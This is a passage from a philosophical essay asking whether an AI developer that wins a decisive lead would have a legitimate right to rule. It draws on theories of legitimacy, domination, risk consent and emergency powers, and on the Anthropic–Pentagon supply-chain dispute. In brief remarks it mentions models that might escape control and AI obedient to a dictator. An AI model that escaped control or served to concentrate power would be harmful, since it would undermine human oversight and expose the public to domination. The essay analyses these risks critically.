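Some alternatives could be worse than private control. A state monopoly would combine the best AI with an army, police and courts, which would make it easier for a head of government to seize power. This is a strong objection to a single national project, but a much weaker one to an inspector who can stop a training run without being able to use the model. A private winner also would not stay separate from the state for long if the armed forces depended on its products.

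Publishing the most capable models would give dangerous abilities to people nobody can supervise, but governments have options other than letting one company keep the models to itself. They could give vetted researchers access to the newest models and allow open release once tests and better defences made it reasonably safe. Ordinary people would still get less power than the developer, but independent experts could find out what it was building.

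Public projects can also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. NASA's Space Launch System rocket first flew in 2022, six years after the deadline Congress had set. But the Manhattan Project tested a bomb less than three years after the army set it up. Public ownership alone does not make a project slow, but a new public laboratory would have to hire staff and build data centres that the companies already have.

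If one company might gain a decisive lead within a year or two, there is no time to build such a laboratory or a large international agency first, and a research commons would be too small to win. But a race does not rule out supervising the developers that already exist, changing who elects their directors, or giving a public body a veto over dangerous training runs, because these measures leave the chips and engineers where they are.

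Tarn's founder would have a case against such measures only if her engineers or her cloud supplier would refuse to stay without her in charge. That can happen, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023, but if a rule applied to every developer in the country, unhappy engineers could not move to a less regulated one without going abroad.

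## The fifth premise: a better outcome gives the right to decide

Suppose Tarn's founder is right about the first four premises. Somebody would have built advanced AI soon anyway, the winner was bound to gain lasting power, she would use it better than her rivals, and Tarn could win only under her command. She wins, and her AI cures diseases and makes energy cheap. She asks for advice, often takes it, and never harms or cheats anyone. According to premise 5, this outcome gives her the right to make decisions that bind everybody else.

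### Good results and the right to rule

In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguished an institution's justification from its legitimacy, which people often confuse. To justify an institution is to show that having it is better than the alternatives, or at least morally acceptable. An institution is legitimate towards particular people if it has the right to impose duties on them and enforce those duties. Simmons compared a state to a business, whose virtues do not make anyone its customer. Even the best plumber in town has no right to fix a stranger's pipes unasked and then charge for the work. Simmons thought that a state likewise needed a person's consent to have rights over that person.

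Tarn's founder can justify her position by showing that every available alternative was worse. This answers a critic who says that Tarn should never have built the AI, but it doesn't give a farmer in Kenya a duty to obey her. That duty would require some history that connects her to the farmer, and the real developers can cite little history of that kind. Angelo reports that Amodei said power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" about it.

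The founder could reply that hardly any government passes this test either, since few citizens have ever consented to theirs. Simmons accepted that conclusion. Most other theories of legitimacy are less strict and give weight to elections, equal votes and independent courts. The founder has none of these, so a less strict standard helps governments much more than it helps her.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives premise 5 better support. Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate for a person if following its instructions, instead of her own judgement, would make her act better by the reasons that already apply to her. A patient, for example, is more likely to take the right dose if she follows the pharmacist's instructions. Tarn's engineers probably know better than the public which models might escape control, so people may have good reason to follow their safety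 instructions.

But this kind of authority extends only as far as the expertise. Raz also excluded matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Skill at training models does not settle how to share the gains from AI, how quickly to replace human work or how much danger to accept for the sake of a cure, because these are partly questions of value.

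In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argued that knowing best doesn't give someone the right to be in charge, and he called the mistaken inference the "expert/boss fallacy". His answer to the would-be ruler was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People also disagree about who the experts are, as the AI founders' distrust of one another shows.

### A kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they use it. His objection does not depend on consent. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he does as he likes only because the master allows it. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit argued that Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* is not free either. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do almost anything, but the law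 and customs of the 1870s would support him if he changed his mind.

Tarn's founder has this kind of power over everyone. She could switch off a hospital's AI, read a journalist's messages or tilt an election. She does none of these things, but the journalist knows that she could and may hesitate to criticise her. Her power can therefore change how people behave even if she never uses it.

A defender might say that only the chance of actual interference matters and that with this founder the chance is zero. Nobody could know that, and she won't live for ever. Suppose each holder of her position has a 95 per cent chance of being as good as she is, and a new one takes over every 20 years. The chance that the first five are all good is:

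0.95⁵ = 77 per cent

Over a century, then, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at least one bad ruler, and a decisive lead might leave nobody able to remove that ruler. Pettit would object even if the chance were zero, because people's liberty would still depend on the ruler's goodwill. Readers who care only about results can reject Pettit's objection and still worry about the risk of a bad ruler.

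Thomas Simpson, in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), replied that nobody can have the freedom Pettit describes. A large enough group of citizens could always overpower a person along with the courts and police who protect him, so everyone is always at somebody's mercy. This objection is good if domination is all or nothing, but much weaker if domination comes in degrees. A million people who want to oppress a neighbour must first find one another, agree and act together, and others can resist at each stage, whereas the founder only has to instruct her AI.

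Pettit does not object to power as such. Police officers and tax collectors interfere with people every day, but he thinks they dominate no one if the people subject to them share control over them on equal terms. A nicer founder therefore can't solve the problem. Tarn's founder could solve it only by accepting elections, courts or other controls strong enough to stop her.

Seth Lazar applied similar ideas to AI in *Power and AI* (2022), where he argued that people who use AI to govern others have to justify what they use their power for, how they exercise it and why they should be the ones to hold it. The benevolent founder has good purposes, and she may also exercise her power well if she follows published rules and hears appeals. But she still has to show that she is the right person to hold that power, and her good purposes don't show this.

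Lazar added a publicity requirement in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out for themselves whether those in power are using it properly. This is hard when those in power exercise it through secret models that even the developers only partly understand. An entirely honest founder could still fail this requirement, because the public would have to take her word for it.

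Making AI obedient would not help, because the better a system follows orders, the more the outcome depends on who gives them. An opinion piece in Common Dreams asks "aligned with whom?" and points out that a system perfectly responsive to a dictator or a profit-seeking company could be badly misaligned with what humanity needs.

### Risks that other people did not accept

The founder also had to take risks to win. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. Whether they need that consent depends on what makes it acceptable to endanger other people.

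On an expected-benefit view, a risk is acceptable if the likely gains outweigh the likely losses. Suppose that advanced AI would give everyone ten more years of healthy life if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that the average person has 40 years left. If p is the chance of disaster, going ahead is worth:

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p years per person

At a risk of 2 per cent, the average person gains nine years. The average gain stays positive until the risk reaches 20 per cent, so a developer who counted only these years could accept nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody. The limit would be much lower if the developer also counted the future generations who would never be born.

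The average also doesn't show who gains. If half of humanity got 20 extra years and the other half got none, the average gain at a 2 per cent risk would still be nine years. But the first half would gain 18.8 years each, while the second half would lose 0.8 years each. The developer's owners would collect profits on top of any extra years.

A strict consent view would give each person a veto. This would protect the unlucky half but forbid almost everything, since every driver and factory puts strangers at some risk. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposed a weaker right. People may expose someone to a risk if the exposure belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this standard because nearly everyone gains from road transport and the rules apply to all drivers. Frontier AI might meet it in a country that taxed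 the profits and spent them on its citizens, but a villager who will never receive any of the money has a strong complaint.

Another way to avoid the veto is to let a public body decide on everyone's behalf. A nuclear plant, for example, needs a licence but not the consent of each neighbour. An elected legislature could authorise a training run in the same way, but it would represent only its own voters, while the risk might reach every country.

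Defenders of the race argument have a strong reply. If a rival would otherwise impose a 30 per cent risk on everyone and this developer would impose 20 per cent, the developer has made everyone safer, including people who will get none of the benefits, so it seems odd to demand their permission. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent for much the same reason. But they may do it only because the patient can't answer and delay would be dangerous, and they have to ask as soon as the patient wakes up. The public has been able to answer all along, and OpenAI's founders, who started work in 2015, had plenty of time to ask legislatures. The developer would also supply the figures of 30 and 20 per cent, and it has an interest in the result.

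### What the public wants

Polls show little sign that Americans have agreed to let the companies decide. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 adults. Eighty per cent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

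Governments have no clear mandate either. In an April 2025 Pew Research Center report, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. These findings are more consistent with outside inspection than with leaving decisions to founders alone or officials alone.

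In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should ever develop it, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for such limits, which is a reason to treat the exact figures with care, but Gallup's results point the same way.

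A poll result doesn't give anyone authority to act, and answers about a technology that few people have studied may change quickly. These polls also leave out everyone outside the United States. Still, a founder who claims that the public would approve if she explained the race to them bears the burden of proof.

### The emergency argument

A defender can give up the claim that good outcomes create a right to rule and argue, more modestly, that people may have to act without authority in an emergency. For example, someone who breaks into a burning house to save a child does not need the owner's permission.

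Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of the extreme case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He considered Britain's decision to bomb German cities when it faced Nazi Germany almost alone. Walzer thought that a "supreme emergency" could override the rule against deliberately killing civilians if the danger was both close and of an exceptional kind, and that Nazi victory met that standard. Most of the bombing took place later in the war, when Britain was no longer in immediate danger of defeat, and he condemned it. He also held that the victims kept their rights even when leaders had to override them.

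In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Clinton Rossiter studied how constitutional governments had handled emergencies in ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He thought democracies sometimes needed to concentrate power to survive, and he listed eleven conditions for doing it safely. They include real necessity, limited duration, powers no wider than the crisis requires, and judgment by someone other than the person who holds the power.

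Necessity is the easiest condition to grant here, because if premises 1 to 4 are true, nothing else would work. But the developers help to create the danger they cite. In international law, articles adopted by a United Nations commission in 2001 bar a state from pleading necessity if it contributed to the situation. A similar rule would count against every developer that joined the race and drove the others to go faster. It would count less against the first developers if rivals really would have started without them.

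The control structures do much worse on duration. A Roman dictator served for at most six months. None of the extra votes at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX or Anthropic lapses when the race ends or the danger passes. Anthropic's special voting share can end, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that this depends on how many founders "or their successors" remain. Emergency powers without a firm end tend to last. Germany's president suspended basic rights after the Reichstag fire in February 1933, and the decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. A race could give its winner a permanent excuse to keep control, because the winner could always say that somebody might catch up.

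The founders' powers also go far beyond what the emergency requires. A developer might need protection against a takeover by a reckless buyer, or against investors who want it to release a dangerous model. Its founders could get both protections from a share that carried only a veto over those decisions. The British government holds a share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce that protects limits on foreign ownership but does not let ministers run the company. Anthropic's founders can use their votes on nearly any general matter put to shareholders. Musk's votes cover SpaceX's rockets and satellites as well as its AI.

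Rossiter insisted that the person who would hold emergency power should not decide when the emergency begins or ends. In Rome, the Senate advised that a dictator was needed and a consul named him. AI developers, by contrast, declare the emergency themselves. Anthropic's trustees come closest to being a separate judge of whether an emergency exists, although founders and employees may be able to overrule them. OpenAI's Foundation is less separate because its board overlaps with the company's. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder picks most or all of the people who could judge.

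If the emergency argument succeeds, it supports a temporary and narrow power under someone else's supervision. A founder could consistently use it to ask a legislature for such a power, but not to justify keeping permanent control of a whole company. Altman has also criticised people who are so worried about catastrophe that they feel "a need to protect the world" and would trade away liberty, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. Rossiter's conditions are meant to guard against that temptation.

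### Four replies from the founders

Some of the founders' replies don't rely on an emergency. One is that nobody has to buy their products. Customers who dislike Claude can use ChatGPT, and the fast switching between the two suggests that many do. This limits how a developer can treat its customers. But a worker whose employer assesses her with AI did not choose the supplier, and a person who might die in an AI accident may not be a customer at all.

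Leaving can also be hard for those who did choose. Marciniak points out that a customer may have adapted its data, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products. He describes such a company's terms of service as "private governance" and thinks the danger to people's rights is greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, and its decisions are opaque and can't be effectively reviewed. Competition currently keeps several providers available. A decisive lead would remove that protection, so a founder who expects one can't rely on customers' freedom to leave.

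Another reply is that a public-benefit company must consider everyone, and that trustees or a foundation oversee it. Anthropic's founders call themselves "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' account of the prospectus. There is some evidence that they mean it. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its compute for research and safety. But a steward looks after something for an owner who can dismiss him, and humanity, the beneficiary named in the mission, cannot sue the directors or choose the trustees.

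Amodei has also said that he and Anthropic's six other founders will donate 80 per cent of their wealth. He made the promise in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" that would bring outsize political influence. The Straits Times describes the pledge in the prospectus as 80 per cent of their personal Anthropic equity, which is narrower if they have other assets. At the offer price, 80 per cent of their equity would be worth about $111 billion.

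The pledge is generous, and it weakens the suspicion that the founders are in the race for the money. It does little to reduce their power to decide, since they can give away most of their stock and still direct the special voting share. Donors also usually choose which causes to support, whereas taxing the money would let voters decide how to spend it. The $111 billion would exceed the Gates Foundation's endowment, which was about $77 billion at the end of 2024. Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power with almost no accountability.

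OpenAI replies that everybody will have access. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" in *Built for broad benefit*, and compared AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. They wrote that broadly shared power is safer than power held by a few companies, governments or individuals. They also want the future to be shaped by people and institutions, "not only by the companies building the most capable systems", and want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

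Access would make a large difference to people's lives and give them some power. A small business with expert legal advice, for example, is harder to bully. But people would not control the system they used. OpenAI would still decide what the personal AGI refused to do, which version people got and whether the company kept a stronger one for itself. People could also lose access if OpenAI were free to withdraw it at will.

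The history of rural electricity also supports a different conclusion from the one Altman and Pachocki draw, because access spread together with public money and, in the cooperatives, with control by users. Private power companies found farms expensive to reach, and around 1930 only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. Access widened largely after 1935, when President Franklin Roosevelt's government began lending money to rural cooperatives. Farmers owned these cooperatives, and each member had one vote. State commissions also regulated the prices of many private utilities.

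OpenAI seems to recognise the gap. According to Shubham (2026), in *“AI should not concentrate power in a few hands,” says Sam Altman*, the company concedes in its April 2026 principles that wider access alone is not enough and that decisions about AI should not rest with a few organisations. It also supports an international body that could slow development, which is further than most of the industry has gone. Until such a body exists, however, OpenAI is still making the decisions that it says should not be left to a few companies.

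### When a company refused an elected government

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense makes the question harder, because the private company wanted more limits on the use of AI than the elected government did. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Talks over wider use began to fail that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

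Anthropic would not let the military use Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department replied that it, "not a private company", had to decide which uses were safe.

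Amodei refused to give way in February 2026. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordering every federal agency to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the same court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Governments had normally used the label only for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

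Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* summarises her finding that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and punished the company for publicly criticising the government. She also found that Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusation beforehand.

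The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

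On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

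The majority's reasoning was close to Pettit's. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but said that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for them that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. Any developer that trains and updates a model has that ability, including one that accepts every contract term the Pentagon proposes.

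Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Openness makes a moral difference because a buyer who knows about a limit can go elsewhere, whereas one who doesn't know may depend on a system that secretly serves somebody else.

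Anthropic also needed little authority to do what it did. George, Williams's chemist, could turn down the weapons job without claiming a right to govern anyone, and a company that declines to sell a product for some purpose leaves the government free to buy another. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". But Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and battle-management software. Michael is a party to the dispute, but if he is right, the company was asking for a larger say in defence policy than its two exceptions suggest.

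Refusing to supply a government also becomes more like ruling as the supplier becomes harder to replace. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, so even in 2026 it could not, or did not want to, drop the model at once. If one company had a decisive lead, its refusal would amount to a veto over national defence that no voter had given it.

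An elected government has the right to make defence policy within the law, but if Judge Lin is right, that does not include a right to punish a supplier for speaking out. The government gets its authority from the same Americans it might have watched, so Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected them against a kind of domination by the state. But that protection would last only as long as Anthropic wanted to provide it, and the company had dropped its pledge to pause in the same week that it stood up to the Pentagon. Congress could write both limits into law or reject them. A developer that disagreed with Congress's decision could still leave the defence business, but it could no longer say it was making a decision that elected lawmakers had failed to make.
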